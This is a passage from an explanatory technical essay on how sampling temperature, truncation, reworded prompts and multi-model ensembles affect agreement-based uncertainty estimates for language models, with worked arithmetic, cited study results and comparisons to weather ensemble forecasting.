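Suppose that, over many such questions, each answer is right as often as the model gives it at T = 1. With enough samples, the most common answer is right 60% of the time at every temperature, because raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order. But the agreement share is 0.78 at T = 0.5 and 0.47 at T = 2, so a reliability diagram would show the same model as overconfident at T = 0.5 and underconfident at T = 2.

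Temperature does affect the accuracy of a single sample, which would be right 53% of the time at T = 0.5, 46% at T = 1 and 40% at T = 2. In practice the effect can be small. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) found no significant difference in multiple-choice accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1 for several models of that time. Stable accuracy is therefore not evidence that the spread of answers is stable.

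A low temperature also hides the less likely answers. Ten samples have a 65% chance of including the third answer at T = 1, but only a 20% chance at T = 0.5.

Temperature affects counts of self-consistent errors, where all the samples repeat one wrong answer. Tan and colleagues drew their 15 samples at T = 0.5. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 and its only rival has 0.1, all 15 samples give the first answer 21% of the time at that temperature but 83% of the time at T = 0.5. Some of the errors they counted would probably have shown disagreement at a higher temperature.

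### When the order of questions changes

With only two possible answers, temperature cannot change which questions look most certain, because it raises the odds of each question's top answer to the power 1/T, which keeps the questions in the same order. Top shares of 0.6 and 0.8 at T = 1 become 0.69 and 0.94 at T = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.67 at T = 2. With unlimited samples, the AUROC of the agreement share would be the same at every temperature.

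With a limited number of samples, a low temperature produces ties between questions. At T = 0.1, ten samples would all agree on 84% of the questions with a probability of 0.6 and on nearly all of those with 0.8, so most questions of both kinds would get the same score.

With more than two answers, the order itself can change. Compare these two questions:

- On question A, the model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5.
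- On question B, it gives one answer 0.45 and each of 55 others 0.01.

| Temperature | Top share, A | Top share, B | Entropy, A | Entropy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.89 |

Question A looks more certain by either measure at T = 1, but question B does at T = 0.5. Their top shares are equal at about T = 0.95, so a small change in temperature can reverse the order.

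Which order is better depends on whether the probabilities at T = 1 are calibrated. If they are, the top answer to B is less likely to be right than either answer to A, and lowering the temperature ranks the questions wrongly. But the 55 unlikely answers might come from random arithmetic slips. The common answer to B could then well be right most of the time, and a lower temperature would improve the ranking by removing noise. We therefore can't determine the best temperature for discrimination from theory alone.

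### Tempering tokens and tempering meanings

Most answers have more than one token, and the software applies the temperature to each token in turn. The temperature's effect on the distribution over meanings therefore depends on how the model words its answers.

Suppose a model answers Shylock with probability 0.6, in six equally likely wordings, and Bassanio with probability 0.4, in a single wording. If every answer begins with the name, the first token decides the meaning, and the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5. If the seven wordings each begin with a different token, the six for Shylock have a probability of 0.1 each and the one for Bassanio has 0.4. At T = 0.5, squaring these and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives Shylock a total of 0.27 and Bassanio 0.73.

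| What the temperature acts on | Shylock at T = 1 | Shylock at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The two meanings directly | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Tokens, with the name first | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Tokens, with the wording first | 0.60 | 0.27 |

In the last row, lowering the temperature changes the majority answer. A lower temperature favours the most likely wording, which may not express the most likely meaning. Similarly, a correct answer that many different chains of thought can reach may be sampled less often than a wrong answer reached by one highly likely chain.

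No formula can therefore convert an agreement share for long answers from one temperature to another. For one-token answers, the conversion is possible in principle. If the samples include every answer, taking the square roots of the shares at T = 0.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the shares at T = 1.

### High temperatures and unlikely tokens

A language model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point in a sentence. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but a high temperature raises the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. As a simplified example, suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.001 equally.

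| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token at one step | Chance of 20 steps without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 32% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | Practically zero |

Real models don't spread the remaining probability equally, and many unlikely tokens are harmless alternatives, so real text breaks down more gradually, though for the same reason. At high temperatures, samples start to differ because of stray words and broken syntax, which reveal little about whether the model can answer correctly. Longer answers are affected more because one bad token can disrupt everything after it.

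Many systems limit this damage with top-p sampling. At each step, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the example above, a top-p of 0.9 would remove every unsuitable token at T = 1.2, because the sensible token alone has a probability of 0.98. At T = 1.5, the sensible token's probability is only 0.68, so the software would have to keep many unsuitable tokens to reach 0.9, and they would still make up 24% of the draws.

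Truncation narrows the ensemble as well. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.92, top-p sampling at 0.9 discards all the alternatives. All the samples then agree, however many are drawn, even if the answer is wrong on 8% of such questions. Without truncation, 15 samples would all agree on it only 29% of the time.

Default settings vary between models. In *Generating with Confidence* (2023), an early study of sampling-based measures, the default temperature and top-p were both 1 for every model except LLaMA 2, which used 0.6 and 0.9. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, LLaMA 2's settings would turn probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.76, 0.24 and 0. Comparing agreement at default settings would therefore make LLaMA 2 look more certain than a model with the same original probabilities whose temperature and top-p were both 1.

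### Rescaling a weather ensemble

Forecasters can also adjust an ensemble's spread by making the starting perturbations larger or smaller, as ECMWF did in February 2001. While errors are still small enough to grow in proportion to their starting size, multiplying every perturbation by 1.25 multiplies each day's spread by 1.25. This can make the average spread match the average error. But if the spread is 2 °C every day while the true uncertainty alternates between 1 °C and 3 °C, the rescaled spread will still be the same every day.

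Walt and colleagues' learned weather model showed this limit. Rescaling its members corrected the overall spread but did not make the spread a better indicator of which forecasts were uncertain.

Changing the temperature affects disagreement less uniformly than multiplying every spread by one factor. On a question with two possible answers, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the share of samples that disagree with the majority from 1% to 9% if the top answer has a probability of 0.99, but only from 40% to 45% if it has 0.6. With more than two answers, changing the temperature can also change which questions show the most disagreement, which multiplying by one factor cannot do. Neither adjustment uses any information about which cases are wrong. If a model gives the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another with the same set of probabilities, the expected disagreement is the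 same for both questions at every temperature.

Raising the temperature may also barely affect a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If there are only two possible answers and one has probability 0.999 at T = 1, it still has probability 0.97 at T = 2. For this reason, Müller and colleagues argue that a higher temperature cannot fix the calibration of models' stated confidence once the distribution has collapsed onto a few values.

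### What happens to AUROC in experiments

Song and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at four temperatures. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The second set of results appears to be from SciQ, based on the accompanying text and matching figures elsewhere in the paper, although the paper's caption labels it TriviaQA too.

| Measure | Questions | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.4 |
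|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.732 |
| Semantic entropy | SciQ | 0.548 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.773 |
| Similarity of wording | TriviaQA | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| Similarity of wording | SciQ | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.713 | 0.770 |
| Stated confidence | TriviaQA | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.578 |
| Stated confidence | SciQ | 0.625 | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.607 |

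Semantic entropy was only slightly better than guessing at T = 0.3, but it was a useful signal at T = 1.4. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could explain the differences between neighbouring temperatures, but the overall rise on SciQ is too large to be explained that way. The rise also depends on the measure of success. On TriviaQA, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) was best at T = 1.0.

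Stated confidence did not improve with temperature, as expected, since it doesn't depend on differences between samples. Song and colleagues' own measure, which also rewords the question, stayed between 0.75 and 0.87 on both question sets with no clear trend, perhaps because rewording adds variety even at low temperature.

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.4 increased semantic entropy on 78% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K but only 26% of the questions in TriviaQA. Short factual answers often stayed the same throughout that range, while a chain of calculations had more points where a random token could change the result.

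Song and colleagues propose using this percentage to compare uncertainty measures without knowing the right answers. But a high percentage is weak evidence that a measure predicts error, because a measure that only reported the temperature setting would score 100%.

Other studies mostly find the best results at T = 1 or a little below it. For models that answer questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports the best AUROCs at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 with Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. Drawing more samples also helped, but the gains were small beyond about 15.

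*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar optimum temperature, between 0.7 and 1.0, for sampling a content-moderation model's reasoning many times and averaging the verdicts. A single chain of reasoning tended to end in a verdict with a probability close to 0 or 1. Averaging over many chains moved some of those probabilities towards the middle.

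*Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) covers the widest range of temperatures, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The task was to match names in a table to entries in a database, and a person could correct a limited number of the most uncertain matches. Accuracy after correction was highest at intermediate temperatures. Low temperatures hid the model's uncertainty, and high ones produced disagreement unrelated to whether the match was right. However, a high temperature also makes the original matches worse, and accuracy after correction doesn't separate this from the effect on disagreement.

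One exception appears in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (2024), where the best AUROC for Llama-2-7B on questions about short passages came at T = 0.3. Llama-2-7B was a base model, and later training had not narrowed its distribution, so it may not have needed as high a temperature to produce varied answers.

Zhao tested a different signal on grade-school mathematics problems. The model completed the solution five times from each step of a chain of reasoning, and Zhao checked whether the entropy of the final answers fell from step to step. Chains with steadily falling entropy were more accurate than the others by 23.1 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. Zhao attributes the pattern to too little variation at low temperatures and added noise at high ones. But with 300 problems, each gap has a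 standard error of about 6 points, so the results show no clear effect of temperature.

Müller and colleagues did not vary the temperature in their study of scientific questions, partly because each extra setting would have required another 685,000 answers. They also argue that temperature mainly alters how much answers vary, not how the uncertainty measures compare. The results on semantic entropy suggest otherwise, at least for short answers.

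A comparison of methods at one temperature may therefore not hold at others. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) studied requests that require a model to call a software function with the right arguments. With ten samples at T = 1, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.72 over eight models on the combined tasks, while a score based only on the token probabilities of one greedy answer averaged 0.76. They conclude that semantic entropy offers no clear advantage for function calls. But the gap of 0.04 is much smaller than the rise of 0.15 or more that Song and colleagues measured for semantic entropy between T = 0.3 and T = 1.4, although on different tasks.

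### One temperature for the answer and another for the samples

Researchers who score a separate answer can draw it at a lower temperature than the samples. Lau and colleagues generated the scored answer at a temperature of 0.01 and the comparison samples at 1. This gives the user a stable answer while still sampling alternatives.

Holding the scored answer fixed also makes a temperature experiment easier to interpret. If researchers instead draw the scored answer at the same temperature as the samples, raising the temperature adds errors that come only from random token choices. These errors are easy to detect because the other samples are unlikely to repeat them, so AUROC could rise while the user gets worse answers.

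### Averaging over temperatures

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) generated the scored answer at a temperature of 0.1 and varied only the temperature of the samples. They tested four models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on trivia, search queries, arithmetic and biomedical questions. The best sampling temperature varied by model and dataset. For Falcon-40B, semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on arithmetic word problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, it worked best at 1.0 on TriviaQA.

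Their solution is to draw each sample at a different temperature. For five samples, they used 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. They compared this method with the best single temperature for each model and question set, which they identified from the test results.

| How the temperature was set | Average shortfall from the best single temperature |
|---|---|
| A different temperature for each sample | 3.77% |
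| The temperature that did best on average for other models and question sets | 5.34% |
| One temperature picked at random | 5.85% |

If the best AUROC were 0.75, these shortfalls would be about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04. Mixing temperatures beat the temperature that was best on average in 63% of comparisons, so the advantage is fairly consistent but small. The benchmark is also slightly inflated, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

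Cecere and colleagues describe their method as statistically on a par with the best temperature, which means that any difference was too small to detect with about 1,000 questions per set. They did not test temperatures above 1, where Song and colleagues got their highest AUROCs.

Mixing temperatures protects the ranking of questions from a poor choice of temperature, but the agreement share still needs to be calibrated. If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, the top answer's average share across the five temperatures above would be 0.78, the same as at a fixed temperature of 0.5.

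*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) describes similar schedules for generating logic programs, with one sample at each of many temperatures. One version concentrates the samples around the middle of the range and another towards the low end. It argues that sampling repeatedly at a few fixed temperatures tends to produce near-duplicates and miss the variety at temperatures in between.

### Fitting the temperature

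A developer who has labelled questions can choose the temperature at which the model best predicts the reference answers. Lamb and colleagues did this for three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question set, they used about 60,000 training questions to find a single temperature that gives the tokens of the reference answers a high probability. They also tried an objective that flattens the distribution wherever the model's top token is wrong. They chose between versions by the Brier score of the grouped answers on 2,000 further questions, then drew ten samples for each question in a separate test set.

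The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.00 to 2.41, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence. None was below 1, which is consistent with the evidence that post-training often narrows the distribution too much.

The table shows the agreement share's calibration error, which is the average gap between the share and the accuracy across groups of answers. Each SQuAD question is about a given passage.

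| Model and questions | Fitted temperature | Error at the setting labelled 1.0 | Error at the setting labelled 0.5 | Error at the fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
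| Qwen-2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

Fitting the temperature clearly improved calibration on the first two question sets. Among the fixed settings, though, 0.5 did better than 1.0, which is odd because 0.5 should do worse if these models need a temperature above 1.

The labels of the two fixed settings may be reversed. For five of the seven confidence measures, Mistral's fitted temperature on TriviaQA was exactly 1.00, so the fitted results should match those labelled 1.0. For four of those five, the calibration error instead matches the setting labelled 0.5 to within 0.001. If the labels are reversed, calibration error on TriviaQA and Natural Questions falls steadily as the temperature rises from 0.5 to 1.0 to the fitted value, as theory predicts. The benefit of fitting would be the same, but the comparison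 between 0.5 and 1.0 should not guide the choice of a default temperature.

On SQuAD, fitting the temperature slightly worsened calibration but improved discrimination. Qwen gets about 94% of these questions right, so an agreement share close to 1 on every question would give a calibration error of only about 0.06. Fitting raised the calibration error from 0.050 or 0.051 at the two fixed settings to 0.058, and raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.569 and 0.666 to 0.780. The extra variation let the entropy separate questions on which the samples had previously agreed.

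More flexible corrections did worse than a single temperature. Lamb and colleagues also trained a small network to choose a separate temperature for each token. For Qwen, the network's calibration error was 0.204 on TriviaQA and 0.315 on Natural Questions, about twice that of the single temperature. They argue that the network improves predictions of filler words, which are frequent but add little meaning, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

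Even with the best single temperature, Qwen had an average gap of 0.155 on Natural Questions. Fitting the temperature to tokens does not guarantee calibrated confidence in meanings, for the reasons given in the Shylock example. The fitted temperature also depends on the questions. For Qwen it was 1.80 on TriviaQA and 2.41 on Natural Questions, so a developer who used the TriviaQA value for Natural Questions would probably leave the model more overconfident than necessary.

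### Variation that remains at a temperature of zero

At T = 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should give identical text. In practice they sometimes differ because, according to the blog zansara, the computed logits may vary between runs.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A server may process a request together with a varying number of others, which can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

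Disagreement at T = 0 is a poor measure of uncertainty. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 would nearly always return the first. Answers vary mainly where two tokens are nearly tied in probability, and the choice between them may affect only the wording. *Generating with Confidence* likewise predicts that sampling-based measures will fail at very low temperatures, and its results were weaker when the temperature was lowered to 0.5.

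Some services do not let users choose the temperature. Ding could not set it for the three Claude models, so part of the difference between their agreement and GPT-4.1's may come from the temperature settings. Users of these services can still measure how often answers that make up a given share of the samples are right, but they would have to repeat the measurement if the provider changed the temperature.

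### What a claim about agreement has to specify

The same level of agreement can correspond to very different model probabilities, depending on the sampling temperature. If there are two possible one-token answers and one gets 90% of the samples, that share corresponds to a probability at T = 1 of 0.75 if the samples were drawn at T = 0.5, and 0.99 if they were drawn at T = 2. A claim that answers with 90% agreement are right 95% of the time should therefore be accompanied by the temperature, any truncation such as top-p, the number of samples, the model version and the type of question. It should also be clear whether the accuracy is for the majority answer or for a separate answer drawn at another temperature.

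Setting two models to the same temperature doesn't make their agreement comparable. On TriviaQA, Lamb and colleagues fitted the temperature for the agreement share at 1.18 for Mistral and 1.80 for Qwen, so at T = 1 the same share would probably have overstated Qwen's accuracy more than Mistral's. Testing each model at several temperatures would show whether a difference in how well agreement predicts error persists or comes from the temperature chosen.

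## Do reworded prompts or several models give more informative disagreement?

Changing the temperature only affects how often one model gives each answer to one wording of a question. A new wording or a different model can produce answers that the first model would almost never give to the original prompt. Weather forecasters also have to choose what to vary, because an ensemble's spread can reflect only the sources of error that its members represent.

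### What forecasters vary

The simplest way to create an ensemble is to add random noise to the analysis, but most of that noise hardly grows. Suppose the starting state can be wrong in 100 independent directions. Over two days, errors grow fourfold in five of them and halve in the other 95. A random error of size 1 has, on average, 5% of its squared size in the growing directions, so after two days its size is about √(0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02. An error of size 1 entirely in the growing directions would reach 4. Real analysis errors do include errors in growing directions, because each analysis relies partly on an earlier short forecast, during which those errors have already grown.

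Forecasters therefore look for perturbations that grow. ECMWF used singular vectors, the perturbations that grow fastest over a set period according to a linearised version of the model. The American centre used bred vectors, which forecasters produce by running two forecasts from slightly different states, shrinking the difference between them back to its original size, adding it to the next analysis and repeating the process until the differences that keep growing dominate.

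Both methods represent errors in the starting state. To represent flaws in the model, forecasters change its physics or use several models.

| What forecasters vary | Source of error | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, with singular or bred vectors | Gaps and errors in the observations | Rewording the question |
| Physics, with random terms or alternative schemes for clouds and other processes | Approximations within one model | Drawing tokens at random |
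| Whole forecast system | Flaws particular to one model or analysis | Asking several models |

The first row is the weakest match. Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, but a user knows exactly what the question is, so rewording it tests whether the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of words.

### A comparison of four forecast systems

In May 1998, several American institutions ran four regional weather models side by side in the Storm and Mesoscale Ensemble Experiment (SAMEX '98). *Objective Verification of the SAMEX '98 Ensemble Forecasts* (Hou, Kalnay and Drogemeier, 1999) compares each model's ensemble to the combined 25-member ensemble and to the four unperturbed control runs alone. The table gives Brier scores for forecasts 36 hours ahead, using ten bins that are equally likely in the long-term record. Lower scores are better, and always giving each bin a 10%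 chance would score 0.090.

| Ensemble | Members | Height of the 500-hectopascal surface | Temperature at 850 hectopascals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eta model, bred vectors | 5 | 0.068 | 0.086 |
| RSM model, bred vectors | 5 | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| ARPS model, scaled errors of earlier forecasts | 5 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| MM5 model, random noise and varied physics | 10 | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| Control runs of all four models | 4 | 0.058 | 0.073 |
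| All members | 25 | 0.056 | 0.069 |

The combined ensemble also beat every single-model ensemble at 12 and 24 hours. Its size can't be the main reason, since the four control runs did almost as well. For height at 36 hours, its score was 0.012 better than the best single model's. Better calibration accounted for 0.007 of this, and the other 0.005 came from separating likely outcomes from unlikely ones more clearly.

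The correlation between spread and error was about 0.4 for the combined ensemble, within the range of 0.36 to 0.53 that Houtekamer's model predicts for a typical perfect ensemble. Among the single models, MM5 had a very low correlation at first but the highest after 24 hours. Hou and colleagues attribute the low initial correlation to MM5's random noise and the later rise to its varied physics.

The evidence covers only eight days in one month, and the Eta model's own analysis served as the truth. The four models also had similar skill, which makes combining them more likely to help.

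### Model error or chaos

The SAMEX control runs differed in both their models and their starting states, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered more. Early ensemble forecasters assumed that the model was nearly perfect over short periods and that most errors came from the starting state, but Orrell argues in *Model error and ensemble forecasting* that model error causes most of the forecast error in the first few days.

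Orrell asks whether any small change to the starting state would have kept the forecast close to the observed weather. If none would, an ensemble that varies only the starting state cannot follow the real weather, however many members it has.

Model error and starting-state error can grow at different rates, so which one is larger may change over time. Suppose model error is 10 metres after one day and grows with the square root of time, while starting-state error begins at 5 metres and doubles every two days. After one day, model error is 10 metres and starting-state error is 7. Both reach 20 metres on day 4, but by day 8 starting-state error is 80 metres and model error is only 28.

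Orrell demonstrates the argument on a 40-variable system tuned to imitate the errors of a real weather model. This shows what large model error does to an ensemble, but not how large the error is in practice. The size of the error depends on what forecasters measure, since a model can predict one city's temperature well while its simulation of the whole atmosphere drifts away from the real one.

### How much error resampling can represent

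For language models, the corresponding question is how much of the error changes when the model answers again. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 estimation questions. They expressed errors in powers of ten and separated each model's average error on a question from the variation between its samples. The average error accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance.

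The errors of two samples had a correlation of 0.906 when the samples came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. These figures should be compared with 0.5, not zero, because even in a sound ensemble all errors are measured against the same truth. If the members and the truth are independent draws with variance σ², each error has variance 2σ² and any two errors have covariance σ², which gives a correlation of 0.5.

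If errors have equal variances, no overall bias and a correlation of ρ, a large ensemble has a spread-skill ratio of

√((1 − ρ)/ρ)

This gives about 0.32 for samples from one model and 0.83 for samples from different models. By this rough calculation, using several models supplies most of the missing spread. Fortuna and Bertalanič sampled at a temperature of 0.4, and the single-model figure would probably be somewhat higher at a temperature of 1.

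Accuracy improved much less. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with ensembles of each model alone, but no mixture was more accurate than the most accurate model.

### Rewording the question

A model can give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer every time to another. Suppose it always answers yes to the first wording and no to the second. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance is zero for each wording but 0.25 overall. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate the two parts with the law of total variance:

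total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages

They apply this to vectors that represent the answers' meanings and use the total to predict errors. They tested it on GPT-3.5 and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, which are all old now. The table gives AUROCs for 12 answers per question.

| Model | Questions | 12 answers to one wording | 2 answers to each of 6 wordings |
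|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Rewording helped the chat model but hardly changed the results for the base model. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, higher than 12 answers to one wording. Rewording also preserved accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved AUROC but lowered accuracy. Cox and colleagues call their AUROCs "calibration", but AUROC measures only discrimination.

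They also conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, because differences between wordings make up more of its variance. With two wordings on TriviaQA, the share was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model. However, their formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero, which gives a share of 50% to any question whose answers are all identical. If the published figures are averages over questions, a model that gives identical answers more often would seem more sensitive. With six wordings, chance alone also gives a share of about 50%, so this distortion mostly disappears. The gap was then only 53.5% to 52.8%, and the AUROCs are better evidence than these shares.

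Rewording can also change what a question means. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, describe a trade-off between varying prompts and keeping them faithful to the task. They found that varied prompts help when a system selects the best of several answers, but that the benefit may disappear under majority voting.

### Another model as a check

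A second model's agreement is informative if it matches the first model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. Let a be the chance of a match when the first model is right, and b the chance when it is wrong. Scoring each answer by whether the second model matches it gives

AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

A copy of the first model always matches it, so a and b are both 1 and the AUROC is 0.5. A model that picks one of four options at random matches 25% of the time whether the first model is right or wrong, so its AUROC is also 0.5. A useful second model therefore has to be reasonably accurate and make different mistakes from the first.

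Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared two ways of predicting a model's errors on 500 MMLU questions. The first used the share of the model's 100 samples that agreed. The second used whether two large models from other families, each answering once, matched the model's answer.

| Model whose errors Ali predicted | AUROC, 100 of its own samples | AUROC, two large models |
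|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.653 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.699 | 0.820 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.677 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.759 | 0.813 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.809 | 0.801 |

For Qwen, the two answers took about 1/22 as much computation as the 100 samples. One of the two models, Gemma-2-9B, was only slightly more accurate than Qwen (73% versus 71%), so greater accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

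Adding answers from other models also helped when the answers were longer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Disagreement within the mixed set had a higher average AUROC on every task, by 0.13 to 0.15 on three of them. On SimpleQA, comparing answers across models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

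Comparing a model's answers with those of other models could reveal errors that its own samples did not. In the 5% of cases where a model's own answers agreed most, its wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than its right answers did. The method is less suited to tasks such as summarising, where two good answers can differ greatly.

### Errors that models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

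Two models that are both wrong can agree more often than random choice would predict, even if they err independently, because some wrong options are chosen more often than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% a third, two such models agree 54% of the time, compared with a third of the time under random choice. Whatever the cause, matching errors make disagreement a weaker predictor of error. Suppose a second model is right on 85% of the questions that the first gets right and wrong on 60% of those it misses. If the two gave the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both missed, disagreement would predict the first model's errors with an AUROC of 0.825. If they did so on 60% of those questions, the AUROC would be 0.745.

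Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err 25% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both err only from 13.0% to 11.1%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, lowered ρ by that amount when a simple classifier read the models' internal activations. False agreement was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With another classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across families.

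They also propose a check that needs no reference answers. If two models each accept both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", they must share an error. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Models' forecasting errors can correlate strongly even when the models misjudge probabilities independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and concludes that asking all three adds little to asking one. But each error is the difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and each forecaster's estimate differs from it by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between their errors would still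 be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models all missed the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. Disagreement could still flag these errors if the models gave different wrong answers.

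### Weak models and cost

The first version of Ali's paper, *Stochastic Sampling is Epistemically Shallow* (2026), compared 100 runs of one model at a temperature of 1 with single runs of 24 models at a temperature of 0. Ali looked for groups of questions whose answers tended to be right or wrong together. At most one such pattern stood out from the noise in the runs of the single model, compared with four across the 24 models. Ali concluded that only a diverse ensemble reveals what a model doesn't know. But a weak model can add disagreement that is unrelated to whether an answer is right.

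Ali withdrew that conclusion in the revised paper. With a separate random draw for every answer, he found no pattern within any model, as expected when the draws are independent. Patterns appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Across models, the largest pattern apart from overall ability depended on one weak model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time. When Ali moved the right answers to other letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. Without that model, only a smaller excess remained.

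Weak models can also make a majority vote less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Which option takes the least computation depends on the models a developer can use. Rewording the prompt works with a single provider but takes extra computation to write the new versions. A second model may need only one answer per question, but if it is clearly more accurate than the first, the developer may do better to just use its answer. The choice of models also matters. In Ali's test on Qwen, agreement with a pair of other models had an average AUROC of 0.671 over all possible pairs, which was not significantly better than the 0.653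 from Qwen's own samples.

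## Can agreement be turned into a calibrated confidence?

Better sources of variation can make disagreement more informative, but answers that 90% of samples agree on may still be right only 70% of the time. Weather forecasters have the same problem, because the spread of an ensemble may not match the size of its errors. They correct for this with statistical post-processing, comparing past forecasts with what happened and adjusting new forecasts accordingly.

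### Correcting a narrow weather ensemble

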